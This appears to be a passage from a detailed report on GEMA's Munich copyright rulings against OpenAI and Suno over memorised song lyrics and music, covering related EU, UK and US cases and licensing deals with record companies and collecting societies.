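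Under American law, Suno had clearly made copies by downloading, converting and backing up the songs. The question was whether the copying for training was fair use, which depends on four factors. GEMA did not ask the court to decide whether the model itself was a copy under American law.

The first factor, the purpose and character of the use, counted against Suno. Courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it is commercial. The Munich judges accepted that training a music generator can be transformative, but held that Suno had not transformed the songs because its system produced recordings substantially similar to the ones it had learned from. Suno also charged money and had got around YouTube's protection, which the court considered bad faith.

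The second factor is the nature of the work. American courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones, which favours songwriters. Suno answered that the songs had already been published and that it wanted only information about style and structure.

The third factor is how much of the work somebody uses. Suno used complete recordings, since a model cannot learn from short excerpts how a song develops. American courts can accept copying whole works if the purpose requires it, especially if the public never sees the copies. GEMA argued that the public did hear the songs, through Suno's output.

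The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the work. GEMA said the generated songs competed directly with the originals. Suno replied that GEMA had not proved that anybody listened to the generated songs instead, and that losing licence fees for training was not a harm the law recognises. The court rejected the fair use defence overall.

Suno had relied on two American decisions from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training a language model on purchased books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced evidence of harm to their market. The Munich court distinguished both cases by the models' output. The authors in *Bartz* had not claimed that the model reproduced their books, and the judge wrote that they would have "a different case" if it did. In *Kadrey*, even special extraction methods produced no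 more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book.

The distinction is fair, and the *Bartz* judge had practically invited it. But the Munich court judged the training of an entire model largely by six recordings that GEMA's own staff had generated. Suno said that such results were very rare and did not change the purpose of the training. An American judge might give that argument more weight, especially if users seldom get recognisable songs. The relevance of the bad-faith finding is also open to question, because the *Kadrey* judge doubted that bad faith matters much. American courts do not have to follow the Munich judgment, and most of the law the Munich court applied comes from cases that did not involve AI.

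### Must Suno stop using GEMA's repertoire?

The court banned four things, with the same maximum penalties as in the OpenAI case. GEMA can enforce each ban before the judgment is final if it provides €150,000 in security.

| What Suno must stop doing with the six pieces | Where |
|---|---|
| Copying them to train a music generator | United States |
| Storing them in a model's parameters | Germany |
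| Communicating them to the public by offering the model or an app that uses it | Germany |
| Copying and communicating altered versions like those GEMA submitted | Germany |

Suno must also disclose its use of four of the pieces and the revenue from it, and pay damages for them. These obligations cover infringements in Germany since 1 July 2023 and training in the United States with no starting date. The court has not set an amount. The obligations do not cover the two Alphaville songs, almost certainly because one of the songwriters did not sign. Each co-author can demand that an infringer stop, but the right to exploit a song belongs to all of them together.

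Suno has to pay €5,049.70 plus interest for GEMA's warning letter, and all the costs of the case, although GEMA lost on the making-available right. Once the judgment is final, GEMA can also publish the result in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

The ban covers five songs and a chorus out of the more than 35 million works in GEMA's repertoire, but some accounts make it sound much broader. The headline *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* (King, 2026) suggests that Suno may no longer use any of GEMA's music, though the article explains that the claims concerned six works. GEMA says that the court agreed Suno should pay for the "systematic use" of its repertoire, but the judgment does not order this, require Suno to take a licence or set a fee.

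Like the ban on OpenAI, this one probably covers later versions of the system but not other songs. GEMA could use the same method to gather evidence for other songs, and Welp calls the evidence so far "just the tip of the iceberg". But one song took 176 attempts, so covering a whole repertoire this way would be slow.

GEMA also goes too far when it says that AI companies need its licences "even under U.S. copyright law". The court accepted that training can be fair use if the output doesn't reproduce the songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* more accurately describes unlicensed training as an infringement if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts.

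### Does it still matter where a company trains its model?

The OpenAI judgment already supported GEMA's principle that payment should not depend on where a company trained its model, at least for memorised songs in a model on a German server. After the Suno judgment, GEMA can also go to court in Munich over the training itself, even if it took place in America. Training in America is therefore a much less reliable way for an American company with German customers to avoid GEMA's claims.

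But the place of training still decides which law applies. The court ruled against Suno because it found that Suno had broken American law. If Suno had trained its model in a country that allows training on protected music without payment, the court would have had to apply that country's law, and GEMA could have lost this claim. Welp acknowledged the problem after the judgment, saying that GEMA needed help from European lawmakers to stop AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

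The judgment's effect also depends on where the servers are. If Suno has removed its model from Germany, the ban on storing the songs there has no effect on it. The ban on offering them to German users would still apply, but the court based that ban partly on the model being stored in Germany. It did not say whether it would have decided the same way about a model that runs only on American servers. GEMA's licence would charge the provider wherever the model is stored, so the judgment only partly supports the principle behind the licence.

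## Could higher courts overturn the rulings?

They could, and OpenAI has already appealed. Both judgments come from the same chamber of a first-instance court. Reed Smith pointed out after the second judgment that no appeal court had yet tested the reasoning the two share.

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (case no. 6 U 3662/25 e). In July 2026, the date of the appeal decision was still blank in the case's entry in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025). A case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending and gives no hearing date.

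Suno could appeal to the same court, according to Conventus Law. The losing side in a German civil case normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment. Journalists were already writing about the judgment's 30 pages on fair use in early September 2026, so Suno's deadline has probably passed. It is unclear whether Suno appealed, but it would be surprising if it had accepted a German ban on training in America.

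GEMA can enforce most of the orders in the meantime, but if it does and then loses on appeal, German law requires it to compensate the other side for the resulting harm, even if GEMA did nothing wrong. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model from Germany, that compensation could far exceed what the nine lyrics are ever likely to earn.

### The route through the courts

The Higher Regional Court can review both facts and law, but it normally accepts the lower court's findings of fact unless it has a concrete reason to doubt them. The losing side can then appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, if it gets permission. That court considers only questions of law.

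The EU's Court of Justice interprets EU rules for national courts but does not hear appeals from them. A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can pause its case, send questions to the EU court and then decide the case itself in line with the answers. Lower courts can choose whether to ask, but a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask unless the answer is obvious or the EU court has already given it.

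The Munich chamber was entitled to decide the OpenAI case without a referral to the EU court. It considered EU law clear enough, given the broad wording of the 2001 copyright directive and earlier EU decisions. But it also acknowledged that no higher court had settled the question and that scholars disagreed, which would make it hard for the Federal Court of Justice to call the answer obvious. If the case gets that far and the EU court has not yet dealt with memorisation, the Federal Court of Justice will probably refer the question.

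A final decision in the OpenAI case is unlikely before 2029 if two more German courts deal with it and it then goes to the EU court. A Budapest court sent that court its questions about Google's chatbot in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, and the EU judges were still deliberating in late November 2026.

### The Hungarian case about dolphins

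The Budapest case, *Like Company v Google*, is the first about generative AI to reach the EU court. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one with news about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, that site published an article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who worried about the animals, although the article mentioned neither.

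Like Company claims that Google trained models on its articles and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which EU law created in 2019 to give publishers control over the online use of their publications. It does not claim copyright in the articles.

Two of the Budapest court's four questions are whether training involves copying that needs the publisher's permission and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception allows it. The other two are about whether a chatbot's answers can copy an article or make it available to the public. The EU court heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber, which it uses for important cases, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*.

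The facts are quite different from those in Munich. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation: it fetches web pages while answering a question and bases its answer on them. GEMA tested ChatGPT without web search. Retrieval can explain Gemini's answer about the dolphins without any memorisation.

Several experts therefore doubted that this was a good case for settling the law on AI training. The European Copyright Society said the facts behind the reference were unclear and urged the judges to be cautious. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, an article on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, called the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

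### What the Advocate General advised

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the EU judges, who often follow it but do not have to.

Advocate General Szpunar thinks the judges should not answer the two training questions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed the questions, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

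In his view, developers may generally train language models on protected works under the text and data mining exception, and this does not unreasonably harm rightsholders. Cornelißen (2026) describes two limits in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not use obvious pirate sites or get around technical protection. They must also respect a valid reservation of use.

Much of Szpunar's opinion fits the Munich judgments. As Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) emphasised, the Munich court had also accepted that the exception covers training, provided the model does not memorise the works. Szpunar's condition about technical protection supports the ruling against Suno over its downloads from YouTube. But his opinion is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that the exception might not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent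 memorisation.

Szpunar's view of reservations could help GEMA. He accepts robots.txt files, but also thinks a reservation in a website's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. GEMA put its reservation in the legal notice on its website. In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court was more favourable to developers, holding that such a declaration is not necessarily machine-readable enough to be effective.

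Thibault Schrepel, who writes about competition, objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) that the whole opinion assumes publishers can bargain with AI companies. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. The criticism applies less to songwriters, because GEMA bargains for over 100,000 of them together. But the lawsuits began partly because AI companies would not negotiate with GEMA either.

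### What would bind the Munich appeal court?

The opinion is not binding, but the judgment will bind the Budapest court and, according to the press release, any other national court that faces a similar issue. The judgment's effect in Munich therefore depends on which questions the EU judges answer.

If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and leaves the training questions unanswered, the Munich appeal court will get no binding answer on whether a model can contain a copy of a song. If it answers them, its interpretation of the reproduction right and the text and data mining exception will apply in Munich too, because the German rules implement the same directives. Even then, it might not address memorisation. The Hungarian case does not require it to, and the press release on Szpunar's opinion does not mention the issue.

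The answers on chatbot output are more likely to affect GEMA. Szpunar proposes three tests, each somewhat different from what the Munich court did.

Under Szpunar's test, an answer copies an article if it recognisably reuses so much of the wording that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The long passages from "Atemlos" and "Bochum" would easily meet this test, since hardly anybody reads lyrics for the facts. The 15 words from "Männer" would probably fail, because they are no substitute for the song. But Szpunar designed the test for the press publishers' right, which protects a publisher's investment. Copyright can protect even a short passage if it is original, so the Munich appeal court could reasonably decline to apply his test to lyrics.

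Szpunar's test for the making-available right is whether an article's wording is "systematically" recognisable when users ask about it. This test is closer to the Suno judgment, where GEMA lost its making-available claim, than to the OpenAI judgment. If the EU court adopts it, OpenAI will have a good argument for overturning that part of the judgment against it.

Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the use is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because it had trained and designed the models. Under Szpunar's test, a provider with a good lyrics filter might not be liable for the occasional chorus that gets through. Such a filter could also let OpenAI avoid liability for future output much more cheaply than retraining its models.

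Some of Szpunar's other conclusions help GEMA. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without restrictions implicitly agree to a chatbot's use of them. OpenAI made a similar argument about lyrics. If the EU court confirms that chatbots can infringe by retelling web pages, GEMA could bring claims over lyrics that a chatbot finds through web search, without proving that the model has memorised them.

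The EU court has not announced a date for its judgment. The Munich appeal court could wait for it, which would be sensible because the two cases raise many of the same questions about AI output.

### Why did an English judge decide the opposite?

One week before the Munich court ruled against OpenAI, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the trained model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

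She accepted the technical experts' explanation that Stable Diffusion learns "the statistics of patterns" and does not store its training images. According to Taylor Wessing, she noted that the training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the model's parameters only 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger, so the model cannot contain all of it.

That is a good argument against the idea that a model stores all its training data, but a model could still store some of it. The nine lyrics in the OpenAI case would fit into a few kilobytes as plain text. The Munich judges gave much the same answer when Suno argued that its model had no room for its training data.

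The two courts also applied different statutes. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It relied instead on a British rule against importing and distributing infringing copies, and argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains, or once contained, a copy of the work. She drew on an English decision, *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy for as long as it held the data.

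GEMA relied directly on the reproduction right, so it did not need the British rule, but it had to show that the lyrics were in models on servers in Germany. The English test differs little in practice, because both courts asked whether the work was in the model.

The evidence explains the different results better than the statutes do. GEMA's lawyers obtained large parts of particular lyrics from ChatGPT with simple questions. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's output, so the judge did not have to decide whether users could get particular photographs out of it. If she had seen evidence like GEMA's, she could have applied her own test and found a copy.

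The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the English one. Their general statements about how models work do conflict, and Suno's system even includes a diffusion model, the same type of technology as Stable Diffusion. But both findings could be correct, because one model can contain "Forever Young" even if another doesn't contain Getty's photographs.

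The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, so a higher English court could still overturn her ruling. Either way, the ruling does not bind German courts. In *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the law firm Osler expects an international consensus to take years.

### Which findings are most at risk?

The findings about individual songs are fairly unlikely to be overturned. OpenAI and Suno both admitted training on the works. The court compared the output with the originals line by line, or note by note, and an appeal court has little reason to repeat that comparison. An appeal court might disagree about "Männer", where the match is short, or "Rasputin", where the chorus has a different melody. GEMA would then lose its claim over that song, but the legal principle would not change.

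OpenAI's best chance on the facts is to challenge the inference that the model contains the lyrics because it can output them. The appeal court could call a technical expert on this, but published research so far mostly supports GEMA on works that a model can reproduce at length, so an expert might not help OpenAI much.

The legal conclusions are more vulnerable than the factual findings. The most important one concerns whether memorised text counts as a copy, and both judgments depend heavily on it. Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* notes that copyright experts dispute it. A higher court could accept every fact about "Atemlos" and still hold that probabilities in a model are not a copy until somebody generates the text. It could also hold that they are a copy but that the text and data mining exception covers it. That would be harder to justify,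 because OpenAI keeps using its models long after training ends.

The finding that providers are responsible for output looks more secure. Szpunar would also hold them responsible in many cases, and it is hard to blame a user for requesting a song's lyrics. The details could still change, especially for companies with effective filters.

The ruling on Suno's American training is probably the most likely to be overturned. An appeal court could decide that section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act does not give German courts jurisdiction over copying in the United States, and the claim would then fail without the court considering fair use. If the appeal court accepts jurisdiction, its decision on fair use will probably be final in Germany, because the Federal Court of Justice does not normally review how lower courts apply foreign law, only whether they took enough care to find out what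 it is.

### What would GEMA have left?

| What the higher courts might hold | What GEMA could still seek payment for |
|---|---|
| Memorised works are copies, and the exception does not cover them | Works that it can show a model has memorised, and infringing output |
| The exception covers memorised copies | Infringing output, and training in the EU on works with a valid reservation |
| A model contains no copies, but providers are responsible for output | The same as in the row above |
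| Memorised works are copies, but users are responsible for output | Works that it can show a model has memorised |
| A model contains no copies, and users are responsible for output | Training in the EU on works with a valid reservation |
| German courts have no power over training in America | Everything it can claim in Germany, but not the American training |

GEMA's licence charges for training, regardless of what the model outputs. If GEMA could claim only for output, it would have little basis for demanding 30 percent of a chatbot's whole income. It could still ask for a fee when a chatbot displays lyrics, as music services already pay such fees, but a provider could avoid the fee by blocking all lyrics. Blocking would be harder for a music generator, which would have to recognise melodies as well as words.

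The reservation of use would become much more important if GEMA lost on memorisation. A valid reservation would give GEMA a broader claim, covering every reserved work that a developer copies in the EU, including the many that no model memorises. But GEMA would have to prove that the reservation was machine-readable and already in place when the developer collected the work. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and GEMA's legal notice dates only from 2024, so for that model GEMA would have to rely on reservations on other people's websites. It would also face the territorial problem, since much of the copying for training happens in America.

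If GEMA won completely on appeal, its position would be much stronger, because AI companies could no longer dismiss the rulings as the opinion of one Munich chamber. But damages would still cover only the works in the two lawsuits. For other works, GEMA would have to negotiate a price or defend its 30 percent rate before the arbitration board.

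## Have the lawsuits brought GEMA any licences?

No company that makes generative AI is publicly known to have taken a licence from GEMA as a result of the lawsuits. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Suno had announced one, and no court had set the damages they owe. The only AI licence GEMA has announced went to Klangio, a German company whose software turns recordings into sheet music. By contrast, the biggest record companies now have licence deals with some of the AI music companies, as Schwarzkopp (2026) noted in *Der KI-Round-up*.

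### How a judgment turns into money

The Munich court did not set the amount of damages because GEMA did not know how often OpenAI and Suno had used the songs. Once the companies disclose this and their revenue from it, GEMA can claim a specific sum. If a company refuses to pay, GEMA has to go back to court over the amount. The only payments to GEMA for which the two judgments set an amount are the fees for its warning letters, which total €9,670.40 plus interest.

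Section 97 of Germany's Copyright Act lets a rightsholder calculate damages based on its own loss, the infringer's profit, or the fee the infringer would have had to pay for permission.

GEMA would struggle to prove its own loss, because it would have to show that people used ChatGPT instead of a paid lyrics service, or Suno instead of Spotify. In the Suno case, GEMA submitted a post by one of Suno's investors, who wrote that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was fed up with a streaming service. The post is awkward for Suno, but it doesn't show how much the composer of "Daddy Cool" lost.

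Claiming the infringer's profit would be no easier. GEMA could claim only the part that came from the infringement, and hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT for the lyrics of songs like "Bochum". A company with high computing costs may also argue that it made no profit.

The remaining method, the licence fee, is probably the most practical. A court would ask what reasonable parties would have agreed, and what other companies have paid for similar rights is good evidence of that. No generative AI company is known to have accepted GEMA's 30 percent rate. GEMA could cite the first signed licence in every later dispute, which would make it worth more to GEMA than the income from it and gives AI companies a good reason not to sign first.

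American law governs the damages for Suno's training in the United States. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA can choose between its actual loss plus Suno's profit and a lump sum set by statute. The lump sum can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, so GEMA could receive at most $600,000 this way for the four pieces for which Suno owes damages. GEMA had not claimed the lump sum when the court ruled, and American law generally allows it only for works registered before the infringement began.

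### Why nine lyrics may earn very little

The hypothetical chatbot with €1 billion of net income from Germany would owe €300,000 to €3 million a year for the whole repertoire if only its music-related income counted. If the nine lyrics accounted for 1% of its music-related uses, their share would be €3,000 to €30,000 a year.

The sums for Suno are just as small. A subscriber who uses the full $10 allowance pays two cents a song, and 30 percent of that is 0.6 cents. At that rate, a million infringing versions of "Atemlos" would come to $6,000.

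GEMA could argue that a famous song is worth much more than its share of a bulk licence, since an advertiser who wanted "Forever Young" would have to pay far more than 0.6 cents. A court might accept this argument for the songs in the lawsuits. But even a generous award would be a single payment for a few hits, while a licence for the repertoire would cover millions of works and bring in money every year, with payments that grow with the provider's income.

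### What the ban is worth

The ban gives GEMA more bargaining power than the damages do. A company deciding whether to pay for a licence will compare the fee with the cost of obeying the ban. If OpenAI really needs six months to train a new model, it could sensibly pay far more than €30,000 a year to keep the old one running.

In July 2026, the court found that the models in question were still running and that GEMA was willing to license the songs, so Suno, too, could avert a ban by taking a licence. The court did not consider damages sufficient, because they would cover only the past and nobody could predict how often Suno would generate the songs in future.

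Each ban covers only a handful of songs, so a company might remove them when it trains its next model and leave the rest of the repertoire unlicensed until GEMA sues again. In a settlement with the record company Warner, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). If the new model does not contain the six pieces from the Munich case, Suno can comply without paying GEMA.

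GEMA's bargaining power therefore depends on companies expecting more lawsuits. GEMA's *FAQ on the AI lawsuit* says it will consider suing other providers.

The law also limits how much GEMA can demand. GEMA has to offer reasonable terms, whereas a record company can ask any price or refuse to license at all. An AI company that accepts it needs a licence from GEMA can deposit the disputed part of the fee and carry on. A ban won by GEMA is therefore less of a threat than one won by a private company, at least to a defendant willing to take a licence.

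### Why has no generative AI company signed?

In DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said that GEMA wanted to negotiate a licence with Suno on equal terms, which had not been possible so far. He said GEMA did not want to wipe Suno out.

AI companies currently risk little by waiting to take a licence. The damages will probably be modest, a higher court may reject the finding that a model contains copies, and a company that pays GEMA can expect similar requests from collecting societies in other countries. An early licence would make sense mainly for a company that wanted good relations with songwriters or feared a ban on a model it could not easily replace.

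The two sides also have opposing aims on price. Holzmüller says that Suno's users make about 7 million songs a day and that around 75,000 of them end up on streaming services. He wants licence fees to make AI music as expensive as human music, because he believes people would then keep choosing human music. An AI company has little reason to agree to a fee meant to remove its main advantage.

GEMA's 30 percent could not do this alone, since it would add less than a cent to the price of a Suno song. Most of the effect would have to come from the charge on later uses, which is the part of the licence with the weakest basis in current law.

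### What the record companies got

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and its rival Udio in the United States in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two companies announced a service trained only on licensed music, according to Telegraph.ng's *Universal Music Group signs first licensing deal for AI music*. Warner settled with both Suno and Udio the following month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. Other deals followed in 2026. *ElevenLabs schließt erste Lizenzvereinbarung mit einem Majorlabel* (Nehrkorn, 2026) covers one between Universal and ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voices.

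| Date | Parties | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Universal and Udio | Settlement and licence for a new service |
| November 2025 | Warner and Udio | Settlement and licence for a new service |
| November 2025 | Warner and Suno | Settlement and licence for new models |
| August 2026 | BMG and Suno | Licence for recordings and songs, and settlement of past use |
| September 2026 | Believe and Suno | Licence for artists and labels that opt in |
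| September 2026 | Universal and ElevenLabs | Partnership lasting several years |

The companies have not published the financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are better or worse than GEMA's 30 percent. Suno's agreements include a share of revenue, according to one of its executives in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). GEMA also wants a share of revenue, so the dispute is mainly about the size of that share and whether Suno owes GEMA anything.

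Since 3 September 2026, Suno has also limited subscribers on its two main plans to 20 or 60 downloads a month, although the plans let them generate 500 or 2,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Fewer downloads mean fewer AI songs on streaming platforms, which protects existing music but also leaves GEMA fewer later uses to charge for.

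The record companies could threaten much larger damages than GEMA could, because German damages compensate the rightsholder and do not punish the infringer. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over 560 recordings, which at up to $150,000 each could cost it $84 million. In August 2026, the judge refused to let them add another 61,026 recordings, which would have raised the possible total by more than $9 billion. Suno was valued at $5.4 billion when it last raised money, in June 2026.

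BMG, owned by the German media group Bertelsmann, announced its deal with Suno twelve days after the Munich ruling. The ruling may have helped, but talks probably began before it, because companies rarely negotiate a worldwide licence in twelve days. Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, had been blocking songs made with Suno since April. It changed its mind because of Suno's new licensed models, and it still excludes songs made with the old ones. These deals are therefore weak evidence that GEMA's lawsuit made Suno more willing to pay.

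### Why a record deal does not clear the song

When Suno downloaded Alphaville's recording of "Forever Young" from YouTube, it copied both the recording and the song. Section 85 of the German Copyright Act gives the producer of a recording exclusive rights in it, while the rights in the melody and words belong to the songwriters.

If the record company licensed this recording to Suno, it would give up only its own claim. Suno would still need permission for the composition, and for the lyrics if it used them. GEMA could bring the same lawsuit again, because it sued over the music and did not rely on any rights in the recording. Likewise, a licence from GEMA would not let anybody train on Alphaville's recording.

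Some of the new deals cover compositions as well as recordings because the companies own both music publishers and record labels. Suno's agreement with BMG covers BMG's recordings and publishing repertoire, according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). CMS noted reports that Suno's deal with Warner also includes compositions by artists who choose to take part.

Even those deals may not cover every share of a song, because songs often have several writers with different publishers, and one publisher can't normally sell the others' shares. GEMA had a similar problem in Munich, where a missing signature from an Alphaville songwriter probably cost it the damages for two songs.

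A publisher also can't license rights that it or its songwriters have already given exclusively to GEMA. GEMA says its mandate agreement covers AI. If so, Suno would still need GEMA's permission to use GEMA members' songs, even if it had signed a deal with their publisher. But neither Munich judgment settled whether the agreement covers AI. If GEMA is wrong, publishers could license AI companies directly and GEMA would lose much of the market it hopes to create.

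### PLAI, the AI licence GEMA has sold

GEMA sells one AI product that includes rights in both songs and recordings. It launched PLAI by GEMA, a dataset for training AI music tools, in July 2026, shortly before the Suno ruling. GEMA says the dataset contains about 178,000 audio files from roughly 57,000 works in more than 60 genres. It comes with detailed descriptions of the music, such as tempo, key, chords, mood and where each section begins and ends.

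GEMA built PLAI with Bailer Music Publishing, Earmotion Audio Creation, Intervox Production Music, Music Sculptor and Sonoton Music, which supply the recordings and descriptions. Much of the music is production music, written for films, television and advertising, and PLAI also includes selected works from GEMA's repertoire. The number of works equals about 0.16 percent of the 35.78 million that GEMA attributes to its members, but other publishers, societies and authors can add theirs.

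PLAI is a different product from the 30 percent licence, and GEMA offers it only for tools that help musicians with their work and whose output does not compete with the music used in training, so a company like Suno could not use it to train a song generator. GEMA said at the launch that PLAI did not affect the question of what generative services owe.

Klangio, the first customer, fits those conditions well. The company, founded in Karlsruhe in 2018, makes software that converts recordings into written notes. Its law firm, SZA Schilling, Zutt & Anschütz (2026), called the agreement GEMA's first licence for AI training data.

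The lawsuits may have encouraged Klangio to sign, since its chief executive mentioned legal certainty as well as fairness. But the company had other reasons to buy. Besides permission to use songs, the licence gives it sound files and detailed descriptions that are not available to the public. As a German company, Klangio would also find it harder than Suno to argue that German law does not apply to its training. The deal shows that an AI company will pay GEMA for a useful dataset, but not that a music generator or chatbot will pay 30 percent of its income.

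GEMA promises everyone who contributes to PLAI "proportionate, appropriate remuneration". It has not published the price Klangio pays, the formula for dividing the money, or the shares that go to composers and to owners of the recordings. Songwriters deciding whether to contribute can't yet estimate what they would earn.

GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said that GEMA was the first collecting society to follow a licensing model with an actual product. That may be true of datasets, but the Swedish society STIM had already licensed a music-generating company in September 2025, as Desmarais (2025) reported in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*.

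## How have other collecting societies responded?

The Swedish society STIM signed its first AI licence two months before GEMA won in Munich, and the Danish society Koda sued Suno one week before. GEMA's victories therefore can't have caused either step, although Koda now cites them to support its case. Since the second ruling, the Canadian society SOCAN has also sued Suno, and PRS for Music in Britain has joined Koda's lawsuit. TONO in Norway has publicly supported GEMA.

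| Society | Country | Main step on AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM | France | Reservation of use | October 2023 |
| STIM | Sweden | Licence for AI services | September 2025 |
| Koda | Denmark | Lawsuit against Suno | November 2025 |
| TONO | Norway | Statements on both Munich rulings | November 2025 and July 2026 |
| SOCAN | Canada | Lawsuit against Suno | September 2026 |
| PRS for Music | United Kingdom | Joined Koda's lawsuit | December 2026 |

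All these societies represent people who would receive the payments the societies are calling for, and some describe the Munich rulings as broader than they are.

### TONO and the "new value gap"

TONO is the Norwegian collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. Its chief executive, Karl Vestli, called the OpenAI ruling "a historic and important victory for music creators" in TONO's statement *OpenAI lost important court case against copyright holders* (17 November 2025). He said the ruling established that AI companies cannot use people's creative work for free and without permission.

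That is too broad for a ruling on nine memorised lyrics. *ChatGPT loses its first copyright case in court* (Baldin, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making the same point about the "limited set of lyrics". TONO does explain the finding on memorisation correctly later in its statement, and it mentions that GEMA lost one of its claims.

Vestli was more cautious about the practical effect, saying a ruling like this "does not solve the whole problem" because this part of the music economy still needs a framework. He wants AI companies to get the rights they need through collective licensing from societies such as TONO.

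Inger Elise Mey, a lawyer and department director at TONO, called the ruling a step towards closing a "new value gap". She argued that AI companies earn enormous revenues from copyrighted content, creating an imbalance if its creators get no share. The phrase recalls the music industry's long campaign against YouTube, which it accused of earning far more from music than it paid for it. In response, the EU's 2019 copyright directive made large upload platforms responsible for getting licences.

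The gap is harder to measure for AI, because YouTube can count how often people play a song, but nobody knows how much "Bochum" contributes to ChatGPT's subscription income. Mey's argument therefore better fits Suno, which sells only music.

When GEMA won its second case, Vestli said in TONO's *GEMA won over Suno* (2026) that nobody may train commercial AI services on copyrighted music without permission. This again goes further than the judgment, which concerned six pieces that Suno's system could reproduce. Jens Skov Thomsen, a lawyer at the Danish Artists' Union, described the ruling more accurately. He said in Nielsen's *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music* that it did not make all AI training illegal and would not bring Danish musicians compensation straight away.

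Vestli hopes that in a few years AI companies will get licences from collecting societies as naturally as streaming services do. But TONO doesn't announce a lawsuit or an AI licence of its own in either of its statements.

### Why a German ruling matters in Norway

One reason is money, since TONO and GEMA collect fees for each other's members under representation agreements. TONO has more than 44,000 members and says it also represents millions of foreign authors. In 2024 it paid out 741.7 million kroner to rightsholders in Norway and abroad.

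If an AI company took GEMA's licence for the German market, Norwegian songwriters could get a share through the agreements between the collecting societies, but only if those agreements cover AI, which is far from certain. GEMA thought it safer to sign special agreements with its own members before suing, and a society can't pass on rights it doesn't hold.

The other reason is legal. Norway is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, so much of EU market law applies there, including the 2001 copyright directive. Norwegian law therefore has to provide the same broad reproduction right that the Munich court applied to OpenAI's models. Norway has been much slower to adopt the 2019 directive, which contains the text and data mining exception, and still had not put it into national law three years after the deadline for EU countries.

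A Munich judgment does not bind Norwegian courts, but they normally follow the EU's Court of Justice on rules that Norway shares. A decision from that court on memorisation would therefore matter much more to TONO than either of GEMA's victories so far. OpenAI has appealed the Munich ruling against it, but Mey said the ruling could become the basis for a common European practice if it stands.

Mey's colleagues also wrote that the American fair use rule does not apply in Europe. That is correct for copying in Europe, but the Munich court later had to consider fair use because GEMA had asked it to judge what Suno did in the United States.

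### What does Koda want from Suno?

Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025. Its evidence includes six Danish songs: Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song", Christopher's "A Beautiful Life", D-A-D's "Sleeping My Day Away", Junior Senior's "Move Your Feet" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae" (Koda, 2025). Koda has published generated tracks next to the originals for comparison.

Koda's claims against Suno resemble GEMA's. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again* reports that Koda accuses Suno of ripping recordings from YouTube and collecting lyrics without permission. Koda wants the court to declare that Suno illegally trained on its members' repertoire and made those works available to the public. Complete Music Update's *Innovation can't be built on stolen goods* (2025) adds that Koda is challenging both the copying for training and the songs Suno generates.

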